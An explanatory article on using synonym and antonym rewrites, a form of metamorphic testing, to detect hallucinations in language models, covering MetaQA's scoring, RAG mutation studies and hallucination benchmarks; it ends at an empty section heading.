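# Detecting language model hallucinations with synonym and antonym rewrites

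## What is metamorphic testing, and why use it on hallucinations?

Metamorphic testing is a way to find faults in a program when the correct output isn't known. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Software engineers have used the technique since the late 1990s. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently. These falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

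To look for a hallucination, the tester takes a statement the model has made, rewrites it once with the same meaning and once with the opposite meaning, and asks the model whether each version is true. If the model accepts both "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge did not open in 1932", at least one of its answers is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing when the bridge opened.

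### Programs whose right answer nobody knows

Ordinary software testing needs an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct. A pocket calculator can serve as the oracle for a program that adds two numbers. Many programs have no practical oracle, which testers call the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but checking that no shorter one exists in a large network amounts to solving the problem again.

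They got round this by running the program a second time with the start and end swapped. If every link is the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B equals the shortest distance from B to A, though the routes may differ if there are ties. A program that returns 12 one way and 15 the other is therefore faulty, whatever the true distance is.

A second example from Chen and colleagues shows why the extra run is worth making even after a correct output. A program looks up numbers in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the range it searches. It correctly returns position 6 for 25, but it has a bug that skips one element each time the search moves to the upper half. Looking up 25's neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the bug because the program finds neither. Chen and colleagues used successful tests, which testers had usually set aside, to create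 new ones.

The rule that links the two runs is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication:

$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

Here *f* is the program and the *x*'s are two or more inputs. Whenever the input relation *R<sub>i</sub>* holds among the inputs, the output relation *R<sub>o</sub>* must hold among the outputs. The original input is the source input, and an input the tester derives from it is a follow-up input. For a program that squares numbers, the input relation is *x*<sub>2</sub> = −*x*<sub>1</sub> and the output relation is *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), because a number and its negative have the same square. If the source input 3 yields 9 and the follow-up input −3 yields −9, the program has a fault.

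The same form applies to sentences. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. If the source input is "The movie is good" and the follow-up input is "The movie is excellent", the label must stay the same. This relation holds only because the labels are coarse. On a five-star scale, a correct system could well rate the second sentence higher, and the relation would be false. Testers therefore have to make sure that a metamorphic relation is true for the task before they start testing.

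Researchers were late to apply metamorphic testing to language software. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 to June 2024 and reviewed 1,024 papers. They found 44 that tested a language system with explicitly stated relations, none of them from before 2018. Those 44 papers contain 191 distinct relations, including synonym and antonym substitution, for 24 tasks. CheckList, an influential early system, had one type of test where the output must stay the same and another where it must change in a given direction. Interest picked up after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Zheng and colleagues, who include T. Y. Chen from the 1998 proposal, surveyed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. In 70 of them, the model is what is being tested.

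### Two kinds of hallucination

Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, introduced MetaQA, which to their knowledge is the first hallucination detector to use synonym and antonym relations. They draw the distinction that matters to anyone building a detector, between output that conflicts with established facts and output that conflicts with what the user has supplied, such as an article to summarise or information from earlier in the conversation.

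An answer can be true and still contradict its source. Suppose a leaflet misprints the height of a 320-metre tower as 230 metres. A model that summarises the leaflet and writes "320 metres" is right about the tower but wrong about the leaflet, and the reverse is true if it writes "230 metres". We therefore have to decide whether to check an answer against the facts or against the source. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents fetched for the question, the standard is those documents, which a checker can consult.

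Conflict with real-world facts is harder to catch, because the checker may have nothing to compare the answer with. Databases and search engines help where they cover the subject, but Yang and colleagues object that coverage is patchy, look-ups are slow, and sending private text to an outside service raises other problems. Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, but companies with closed models often do not release them. Metamorphic testing was made for situations like this, where the checker has a chatbot's answer but no oracle.

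How often do leading models produce this sort of falsehood? Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, has a benchmark for it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents and no search tool. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, and they add that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions,

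$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that, of the questions the model failed to get fully right, it gave a wrong answer to half and gave a partial answer or admitted ignorance on the rest. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

Leading models' hallucination rates differ widely on the current version of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in mid-November, reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their longest reasoning setting. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is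 4%, which Gemini 4 Carbon reaches at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the other 42%, and it gave wrong answers to roughly 5% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, but still often guesses when it does not know the answer. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A year earlier, Jackson and colleagues measured 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, but on an older set of questions. Artificial Analysis has since dropped those that had become too easy.

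### The synonym and antonym relations

Yang and colleagues illustrate their two relations with a question about the most popular sport in Japan. The model answers, "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan", and this statement is the source input. A synonym rewrite is meant to keep the statement's meaning, as in "Japan holds baseball as its most widely embraced sport." An antonym rewrite is meant to reverse the meaning, through an opposite word or negation, as in "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball." Both rewrites are follow-up inputs. A verifier model, which in MetaQA is the same model that gave the answer, judges whether each one is true. The verdict must stay the same for the synonym rewrite and reverse for the antonym rewrite.

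In the study of language inference, one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, and the pair is neutral if neither relation holds. A good synonym rewrite and its source entail each other, while an antonym rewrite contradicts its source. However, contradicting a false statement does not always produce a true one. "Football is the most popular sport in Japan" contradicts the statement about baseball, but if the favourite were sumo, both would be false and a verifier would be right to reject both. Plain negation avoids this problem because a statement and its negation cannot both be false.

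If the rewrites are sound, a violation proves there is an error somewhere. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a verifier that accepts both is wrong at least once. The same is true of a verifier that accepts a statement but rejects its synonym rewrite. Zheng and colleagues describe a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition for correctness, which means that a system that violates it is incorrect.

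The violation does not show which output is false. Cho and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and the answer depended on whether a man was performing. GPT-4 first answered "neutral", then switched to "entailment" when the researchers paraphrased the input. The first answer was right, because the man could have been playing at home, so the error the test found was in the follow-up output. In hallucination detection, a pattern like this causes a false alarm, because the detector flags a correct answer when the model has misjudged a rewording of it.

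The fault may not lie in the model's knowledge at all. The rewrite may have accidentally changed the meaning, in which case the input relation never held and the test was invalid. The model may also, by chance, respond differently to the same input on different runs, depending partly on its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each next word.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A program that returns *x*² + 1 instead of *x*² gives 10 for both 3 and −3. It satisfies the sign relation for every number, but its output is always wrong. Chen and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in program checkers, which are small programs that verify the output of other programs. An output that the checker rejects is definitely incorrect, but one that it accepts may also be incorrect. A language model can similarly make a consistent error, a false answer that it maintains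 under every rewording. The verifier then accepts the synonym rewrites and rejects the antonym rewrites, as it would for a true statement.

So logic supports only half of the method. Yang and colleagues openly state the other half as a hypothesis: if a response is a hallucination, it will violate the relations. This is reasonable for guesses, because a model with no firm information about a date may well accept it in one wording and reject it in another. It is much less reasonable for a popular misconception that appeared thousands of times in the model's training text. Experiments are needed to measure how often the hypothesis holds.

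### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

Experiments of this kind compare a detector's flags with human judgements or a trusted answer key. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them hallucinations, and a detector flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 20 | 10 (misses) | 30 |
| Correct answer | 5 (false alarms) | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

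Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations, here 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 20 out of 30, or 0.67. A cautious detector tends to have high precision and low recall, since it flags little and misses a lot, and an eager one the opposite. F1 combines the two in a single number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

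The F1 score for the table is 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector with very low recall gets a low F1 even if its precision is perfect.

Accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1, because a detector that never flagged anything would be correct on 70 of the 100 answers and find no hallucinations. F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flagged all 100 answers without examining them would have a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. If 50 of the 100 answers were hallucinations, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.67.

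## How does rewriting a passage expose inconsistent answers?

Synonym and antonym rewrites can also test a model's reading comprehension. The tester gives the model a passage and a question, changes a word in the passage and asks the same question again. The metamorphic relation here is that the answer must change if the new word affects what the question asks about, and otherwise stay the same.

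In an invented example, the passage reads "Adults with high blood pressure took the drug every morning for twelve weeks. It lowered their blood pressure." The question is "Did the drug lower their blood pressure?" and the correct answer is yes. Three follow-up inputs each change one word. The model gets each changed version in a separate conversation that doesn't include the original.

| Change to the passage | Required answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
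|---|---|---|
| "lowered" becomes "reduced" | Yes, as before | Oversensitivity to wording |
| "lowered" becomes "raised" | No | Answering from memory, or misreading |
| "morning" becomes "evening" | Yes, as before | Misreading, or oversensitivity to an irrelevant detail |

A tester needs both synonym and antonym rewrites. A model that answered yes to every question would pass with "reduced" and "evening" without using the passage, and only the antonym "raised" would expose it.

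### Memory or misreading?

If the model answers yes when the passage says "raised", it may have misread the sentence, or it may have relied on what it learned in training, since drugs in blood pressure trials usually lower blood pressure. A yes/no question cannot distinguish these explanations because both lead to the same wrong answer.

A question with many possible answers can show where a wrong answer came from. Suppose the passage describes a famous real trial that found a drop of 9 points over 12 weeks, and the tester changes the 9 to 14. If the model answers 9, it has probably recalled the published result. If it answers 12, it has more likely confused the number of weeks with the size of the drop.

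*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a similar way. It replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics with invented ones, keeping the structure of each text. Some questions then had a new correct answer and others kept the old one. A third group of questions required information the text did not contain, so the model had to decline.

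On reasoning questions whose answer changed, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the invented text. But when they failed, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names and dates evidently helped the models reason, but direct recall explained few of their errors. Failing an antonym rewrite is therefore weak evidence that a model answered from memory.

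Recall may matter more in the drug example, where only one word changes and the rest is familiar. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. They attribute the dip to conflict between the text and what the model learned in training.

A model can also detect the change and still keep its old answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on pairs of drug-safety questions in which one patient detail, such as age or kidney function, determines whether a warning applies. On average, the models got both questions in a pair right only 20.0% of the time, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 48.3% of the time. Models correctly answered 57.7% of the questions where the warning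 applied, but only 37.1% of those where it no longer did.

When the models got the second kind wrong, their explanations mentioned the changed detail in 85.6% of cases, but in 69.8% they still chose the same drug. One model, Lingshu-32B, was asked about a patient whose kidneys worked well enough that a rule about reducing the tramadol dose did not apply. It wrote that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose but still chose tramadol, so misreading does not describe the error well. However, the questions do not state the safety rules, so some failures may come from gaps in medical knowledge.

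To pass the "raised" test, a model must follow the passage even if the passage is false, which is the right standard for reading but can have odd results. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a case study in which the word "toaster" replaced a treatment in medical evidence. The researchers had trained a simple classifier to separate real treatments from non-medical terms using the internal states of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled "toaster" as a treatment. Random medical text of similar length did not have this effect.

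### Why the required answer depends on the question

Whether replacing a word with its antonym should change the answer depends on the question. The answer to "Did the drug change their blood pressure?" is yes whether the passage contains "lowered" or "raised". The answer to "When did they take the drug?" depends on the word "evening", so replacing "lowered" with "raised" doesn't affect it.

Negation can also leave a question without a definite answer. If the passage reads "It did not lower their blood pressure", the answer to the original question is no, but a reader asked what happened to the patients' blood pressure cannot tell whether it rose or stayed the same.

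The older dataset *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) shows how often reversing a statement leaves the correct answer unchanged. Paid workers edited Wikipedia passages that contained a negation and wrote questions about what the negated statement implied. When they made the negated statement affirmative, the correct answer changed for 77.7% of the questions. When they kept the negation but changed which part of the statement it applied to, the answer changed for 70.6%. A tester who required a new answer after every reversal would therefore have marked correct answers wrong on more than a fifth of the questions, even though the workers wrote those questions to target the negated statement.

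The best model in that study, a question-answering system called UnifiedQA-v2, was much more accurate when moving the negation in a passage preserved the correct answer than when it changed it. Among questions the model had answered correctly on the original passage, it was right 91.0% of the time when the answer stayed the same and 63.2% of the time when the answer changed. Testing only with synonym rewrites would have missed most of this weakness, because they are meant to keep the answer the same.

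Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, an early framework for metamorphic testing of language models, used a cruder rule. For a model *M*, an input text *x*, an instruction *p* and a rewrite *P*, it has one template for changes that preserve meaning and another for changes that alter it:

$$M(x, p) = M(P(x), p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(x, p) \neq M(P(x), p)$$

Synonym replacement uses the template that requires the two outputs to be equal, and antonym replacement uses the one that requires them to differ. The antonym template is too strict for many inputs. For example, if a review praises a phone's screen, battery and camera, changing "a good camera" to "a bad camera" leaves it positive overall, so a correct sentiment classifier would give the same output and violate the relation.

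Antonyms were a small part of METAL, which had 13 kinds of change, including typos and added words. Hyun and colleagues applied it to PaLM, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, all since superseded. They ranked the changes by how often each caused violations, weighted by how close the new text stayed to the original, because nonsensical rewrites cause violations too. In one bad rewrite, "really bad for the body" became "truly regretful for the dead body". Synonym replacement ranked highest for question answering and summarisation.

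### Rewriting the question as well

The tester can put the antonym in the question instead of the passage. With the original passage, the answer to "Did the drug raise their blood pressure?" is no. If the tester also changes "lowered" to "raised" in the passage, the two reversals cancel and the answer is yes again. A tester who changes both therefore has to work out the combined effect before deciding which answer to require.

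Researchers tested reading software this way before ChatGPT. In *Validation on Machine Reading Comprehension Software Without Annotated Labels*, Chen, Jin and Xie (2021) defined seven relations and ran them on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about passages, without using its answer key. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of relations lists changes to the question separately from changes to the accompanying text.

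In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) mostly rewrote questions. They made four new versions of each of 350 logic questions. Adding one negation, as in "Is the ground not wet?", must turn yes into no and no into yes. "Cannot be determined" must stay the same, because a text that does not show whether the ground is wet also does not show whether the ground is dry. A double negation or a change to the passive voice must not change the answer.

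GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them. It answered both the original and the negated question correctly in 94.6% of cases, compared with 84.6% for double negation. The lowest of these paired scores was 72.4% for contraposition, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, got all five versions right 96.9% of the time.

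Extra reasoning did not always help. At its high reasoning setting, the larger GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions about words such as "all" and "some", and all of those answers were wrong. These errors come from excessive caution, not from asserting two contradictory things, but a simple count of violations includes both kinds of error without separating them.

### Changing the documents behind a RAG system

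In a RAG system, the passage comes from a collection of stored documents. The system splits the documents into short chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then fetches the chunks closest in meaning to the question. The tester can change the stored documents before this search or the retrieved chunks after it.

Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *When Knowledge Changes*, tested both. If *q* is the question, *C* the document collection, *R* the retriever and *G* the model that writes the answer, the original answer is

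$$y = G(q, R(q, C))$$

A change *δ* to the collection gives the new answer *G*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *δ*(*C*))), whereas a change to the retrieved text gives *G*(*q*, *δ*(*R*(*q*, *C*))). Suppose a hospital's collection contains the passage about the drug. If the tester writes "raised" into the stored copy and the system still answers yes, the retriever may have fetched a different document. If the tester instead changes the retrieved text, the word is certain to reach the model, so the error must come from the model. Testing after retrieval also takes less computation, since the system does not have to process its documents again. Another method, MetaRAG, rewrites statements from the answer instead of the documents.

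Kim and colleagues defined 11 mutation operators, standard ways of altering the documents, chunks or retriever settings. The table lists each operator, the answer it normally requires, and its lowest and highest violation rates across five datasets. Three operators make sense only before retrieval.

| Operator | What it does | Required answer | Violations, before retrieval | Violations, after retrieval |
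|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual noise | Adds a claim that contradicts the relevant fact | Reflects the new claim or notes the conflict | 11.5–27.6% | 18.0–27.0% |
| Semantic noise | Adds off-topic sentences | Same | 2.9–11.4% | 1.0–9.3% |
| Supportive noise | Adds on-topic filler without facts | Same | 1.4–7.8% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Datatype noise | Adds code, web links or data | Same | 1.3–7.4% | 2.3–9.0% |
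| Illegal sentence noise | Adds strings of random words | Same | 1.9–8.2% | 2.0–9.3% |
| Orthographic noise | Adds typos | Same | 2.3–9.0% | 1.9–9.7% |
| Chunk merge | Joins neighbouring chunks | Same | 2.3–8.1% | – |
| Chunk split | Divides chunks | Same | 5.0–14.7% | 2.0–9.0% |
| Chunk shift | Moves the boundaries between chunks | Same | 7.3–11.0% | 1.3–8.3% |
| Embedding swap | Replaces the model that represents meaning as numbers | Same | 0.0–13.6% | – |
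| Top-*k* change | Fetches three chunks instead of one | Same | 2.1–9.3% | – |

Of the eleven operators, only counterfactual noise partly resembles an antonym rewrite. An antonym rewrite replaces "lowered" with "raised", while counterfactual noise keeps "lowered" and adds a sentence claiming that the drug raised blood pressure, so the document contradicts itself. With the other ten operators, the answer must stay the same, as it must with a synonym rewrite, but none of them rewords a statement.

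Enough noise could destroy the evidence, so the required answer can differ from the one in the table. A judge model therefore checks whether each altered version, or mutant, still contains what the question needs. If it does, the answer must stay the same, and a refusal to answer counts as a violation. Otherwise the answer must change, and a refusal counts as a pass. This second rule is lenient, because a system that refused to answer after "lowered" became "raised" would pass even though the altered passage plainly contains the answer.

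Four of the datasets consist of questions about financial documents, mostly with numerical answers. The fifth, RepLiQA, has documents about invented people and places. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5-mini consistently got wrong without the documents and right with them, which largely rules out answers from memory. They then sampled 300 questions per dataset and ran 19 tests on each question, producing 28,500 mutants.

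Average violation rates ranged from 4.9% to 10.2%, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. The two sets of tests mostly found different faults, with an average overlap of 12% to 18% on the financial datasets and 45% on RepLiQA. In one RepLiQA test, the system correctly answered that a runner's obstacle in marathon training was a minor ankle sprain. When the chunk boundaries moved but the document stayed the same, the system retrieved a different fragment and answered that the obstacle was combining training with a full-time job.

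Counterfactual noise caused the most violations on every dataset, with rates of up to 27.6%. In one case, the system kept its original answer about a yoga studio's new class even though a sentence in the retrieved text now contradicted it. Ideally, it would have pointed out the conflict. But it's debatable whether sticking with one of two contradictory sentences is the same sort of mistake as ignoring the only evidence available. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a true antonym rewrite would expose an inconsistent answer.

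#### How good are the verdicts?

Kim and colleagues also compared the violations with the datasets' correct answers. Their method had an F1 score of 0.927 on RepLiQA (precision 0.963, recall 0.894) and 1.000 on the four financial datasets. They compared it with four metrics from RAGAS, a toolkit that scores a single answer and its retrieved text. The best RAGAS result was 0.570 on RepLiQA, and no RAGAS metric exceeded 0.176 on the financial data.

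The perfect scores mean very little because the researchers had kept only original answers that matched the correct ones. When a rewrite should preserve the answer, comparing the new answer with the original is therefore much the same as comparing it with the correct answer, and the two checks are identical when the answers are single numbers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. The score of 0.927 is more informative because it shows that a judge model can compare free-text answers fairly reliably. But it doesn't show how the method performs when the original answer is wrong, which matters most for finding hallucinations.

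The comparison also disadvantages RAGAS, whose metrics were not designed to detect a change between two runs. On the FinQA dataset, its Answer Relevancy metric caught every fault, but only 6% of its flags were correct. Faults made up about 6% of the cases, so flagging every answer would have done as well.

To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 100 RepLiQA pairs by hand. They agreed with each other on whether the two answers were equivalent in 98% of pairs, and on whether the rewrite had preserved the evidence in 99%. Each agreed with the judge 93% to 95% of the time. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judge accepted as equivalent answers that the researchers considered different, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023". When the researchers ran the final verdict five more times on another 100 cases, the verdicts were unanimous in 94. These results suggest the judge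 is reliable overall, but only four of the hand-labelled pairs were violations, too few to tell how many flagged faults are real. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers, invented the counterfactual claims and judged the results, so other models may behave differently.

#### Can the faults be repaired?

Kim and colleagues tried to repair 1,925 of the faults, and at least one remedy worked for 43.1% of them. For changes made before retrieval, fetching five chunks instead of one repaired 32.5%. Reranking, in which a language model picks the most relevant pieces of the retrieved text, repaired 30.8%. For changes made after retrieval, replacing GPT-5-mini with the stronger GPT-5.4 repaired 32.6%, and reranking repaired 23.2%. Together, the remedies repaired between 47.3% and 63.0% of faults on the financial datasets, but only 10.2% on RepLiQA.

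Faults from counterfactual noise were harder to repair by changing the retrieval. Fetching five chunks resolved 16.4% of those introduced before retrieval, while using the stronger model resolved 37.3% of those introduced after it. One of the failures shows that the required answer is unsettled. The researchers inserted a false claim that an app could not convert currencies, and GPT-5.4 adopted it. They counted this as an unrepaired fault because the answer contradicted the original facts, but under their own relation for altered evidence, an answer that reflects the inserted claim is correct.

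## How does rewriting the model's own answer produce a hallucination score?

People usually ask chatbots factual questions without supplying a passage, so the tester can alter only the answer. Yang and colleagues' detector, MetaQA, rewrites that answer and asks the model whether each rewrite is true. It then averages penalties for the wrong verdicts into a hallucination score and flags the answer if the score reaches a threshold.

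### From one answer to ten verdicts

MetaQA first prompts the model for a brief answer, summarised in short, accurate sentences. Chatbots tend to explain at length, and a paragraph with several claims is hard to negate cleanly.

The same model then rewrites its answer. Yang and colleagues describe three types of rewrite in terms of a sentence's subject, verb and object. The table shows each type applied to the answer "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*".

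| Type | Kind of rewrite | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | Synonym | Subject and object stay, other words change | George Eliot penned *Middlemarch*. |
| Inversion | Synonym | Subject and object swap places, and the verb adapts | *Middlemarch* is the work of George Eliot. |
| Negation | Antonym | Subject and object stay, the verb becomes negative | George Eliot did not write *Middlemarch*. |

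One prompt asks for the synonym rewrites and another for the antonym rewrites. Both include the example about baseball in Japan and ask for a numbered list of meaningful sentences that add no information beyond the question and the answer. A single word such as "Baseball" would not work because it makes no claim for the verifier to judge.

The antonym prompt mentions antonyms in its title but requests only negations. Each negation must directly contradict the original answer rather than make a different statement. This rules out a sentence like "Football is the most popular sport in Japan", because it and the original answer could both be false. The prompt also includes a warning against double negations, which accidentally restore the original meaning.

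The verifier judges each rewrite in a separate query and replies Yes, No or Not sure. Yang and colleagues separate the queries so that earlier outputs don't bias later ones. If the model saw all the rewrites together, it could easily make its verdicts consistent, and the test would then reveal very little.

With five rewrites of each kind, the procedure takes about 13 queries: one for the answer, two for the rewrites and ten for the verdicts. Yang and colleagues found that each extra rewrite improved detection less than the one before, and they chose ten in total as the best balance between performance and resource use. On GPT-3.5, a full check used about 16 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the answer alone.

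### Turning the verdicts into a score

Each verdict carries a penalty, which depends on the kind of rewrite.

| Verdict | Penalty for a synonym rewrite | Penalty for an antonym rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | 1 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues' formula for antonym rewrites contains a misprint. It lists "Not Sure" twice, with penalties of 0 and 0.5, and omits "No". The penalty of 0 belongs to "No", since Yang and colleagues write that they expect that verdict on the antonym rewrites of a correct answer. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025), which adapts the method to RAG systems, prints the scheme correctly.

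A "not sure" verdict counts as half a point because Yang and colleagues consider it equally likely to indicate a hallucination or a fact. They rarely saw this verdict.

The hallucination score is the average penalty. For *N* synonym rewrites with penalties *p*<sup>syn</sup> and *M* antonym rewrites with penalties *p*<sup>ant</sup>,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\text{syn}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\text{ant}}}{N + M}$$

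MetaQA flags the answer if *S* is at or above the threshold, which is 0.5 by default.

In an invented example, a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*. The table shows the verdicts for the correct answer, George Eliot, and for a wrong answer, Charlotte Brontë. In each rewrite, X stands for the name in the answer.

| Rewrite | Verdict for Eliot | Penalty | Verdict for Brontë | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
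| **Synonym rewrites** | | | | |
| X penned *Middlemarch*. | Yes | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| X authored *Middlemarch*. | Yes | 0 | No | 1 |
| X is the writer of *Middlemarch*. | Yes | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| The author of *Middlemarch* is X. | Yes | 0 | No | 1 |
| *Middlemarch* is the work of X. | Yes | 0 | No | 1 |
| **Antonym rewrites** | | | | |
| X did not write *Middlemarch*. | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| X is not the author of *Middlemarch*. | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |
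| The author of *Middlemarch* is not X. | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| *Middlemarch* is not the work of X. | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Someone other than X wrote *Middlemarch*. | Not sure | 0.5 | Not sure | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | **0.05** | | **0.65** |

The true answer scores 0.5/10, or 0.05, and passes. The 0.5 comes from the last rewrite, where the verifier might return an uncertain verdict because George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. The false answer scores 6.5/10, or 0.65, so MetaQA flags it. If the verifier had wrongly treated Brontë as correct across every rewrite, the false answer would have scored 0.

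For a score of 1, the verifier must also be consistent, rejecting every synonym rewrite and accepting every antonym rewrite. A high score therefore means that the model's verdicts mostly contradict its original answer, whereas guessing tends to produce a score near 0.5.

Yang and colleagues give a real example of this disagreement. A model answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, which is a myth, but then rejected the synonym rewrites of its answer and accepted most of the antonym ones. The answer scored 0.75, so the method flags it as a hallucination at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

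### Why the score needs both kinds of rewrite

Suppose there are *n* rewrites of each kind and the verifier never replies "Not sure". Let *s* be the probability that it says Yes to a synonym rewrite, and *a* the probability that it says Yes to an antonym rewrite. A synonym rewrite costs a point when the verdict is No, which happens with probability 1 − *s*, so the synonym rewrites cost *n*(1 − *s*) points on average. An antonym rewrite costs a point when the verdict is Yes, so the antonym rewrites cost *na* points on average. Dividing the sum by the 2*n* rewrites gives the expected score:

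$$E[S] = \frac{n(1-s) + na}{2n} = \frac{1 - s + a}{2}$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of the synonym rewrites and 10% of the antonym rewrites, the expected score is 0.1. The formula also equals 0.5 − (*s* − *a*)/2, so the score depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates. It falls below 0.5 when the verifier accepts synonym rewrites more often than antonym rewrites.

The next table compares this score with what each kind of rewrite would give alone.

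| Verifier's behaviour | *s* | *a* | Synonym rewrites only | Antonym rewrites only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always upholds the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always contradicts the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says Yes to everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Says No to everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With synonym rewrites alone, a verifier that always answers Yes gives every answer a perfect score of 0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar problem with models used as judges: a judge that labels every response correct reports the same accuracy whatever the true figure is. With antonym rewrites alone, the same verifier gives every answer the worst score, 1. With both kinds of rewrite, it gives every answer 0.5, which doesn't look like evidence that the answers are true.

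MetaQA flags scores of "0.5 or more", so if the verifier always returned Yes, it would flag every answer, true or false, whereas a rule of "more than 0.5" would flag none. Sok and colleagues describe their rule once as exceeding the threshold and once as reaching it. The choice doesn't affect how most scores are classified, but it decides the outcome for any verifier whose output doesn't depend on the content of the rewrites.

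There also have to be as many synonym rewrites as antonym rewrites. A verifier that always says Yes scores *M*/(*N* + *M*), the share of antonym rewrites. If the tester starts with five of each and discards a faulty antonym rewrite, the score drops to 4/9, or 0.44, and every answer passes. Discarding a synonym rewrite instead raises the score to 5/9, or 0.56, and every answer fails. The formula from Yang and colleagues allows unequal numbers, whereas Sok and colleagues use the same number of each.

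Researchers who try to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity use almost the same average. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) paired each question with the answer "Yes" and the answer "No", and combined the model's reactions to the two. In the notation of *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the prediction is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))}{2}$$

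where *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) are the estimated probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. A prediction above 0.5 counts as a yes. With *s* and *a* in place of the two probabilities, this is one minus the expected hallucination score. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gives the reason for averaging, which is that it reduces bias from asymmetric phrasing.

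### How biased are real verifiers?

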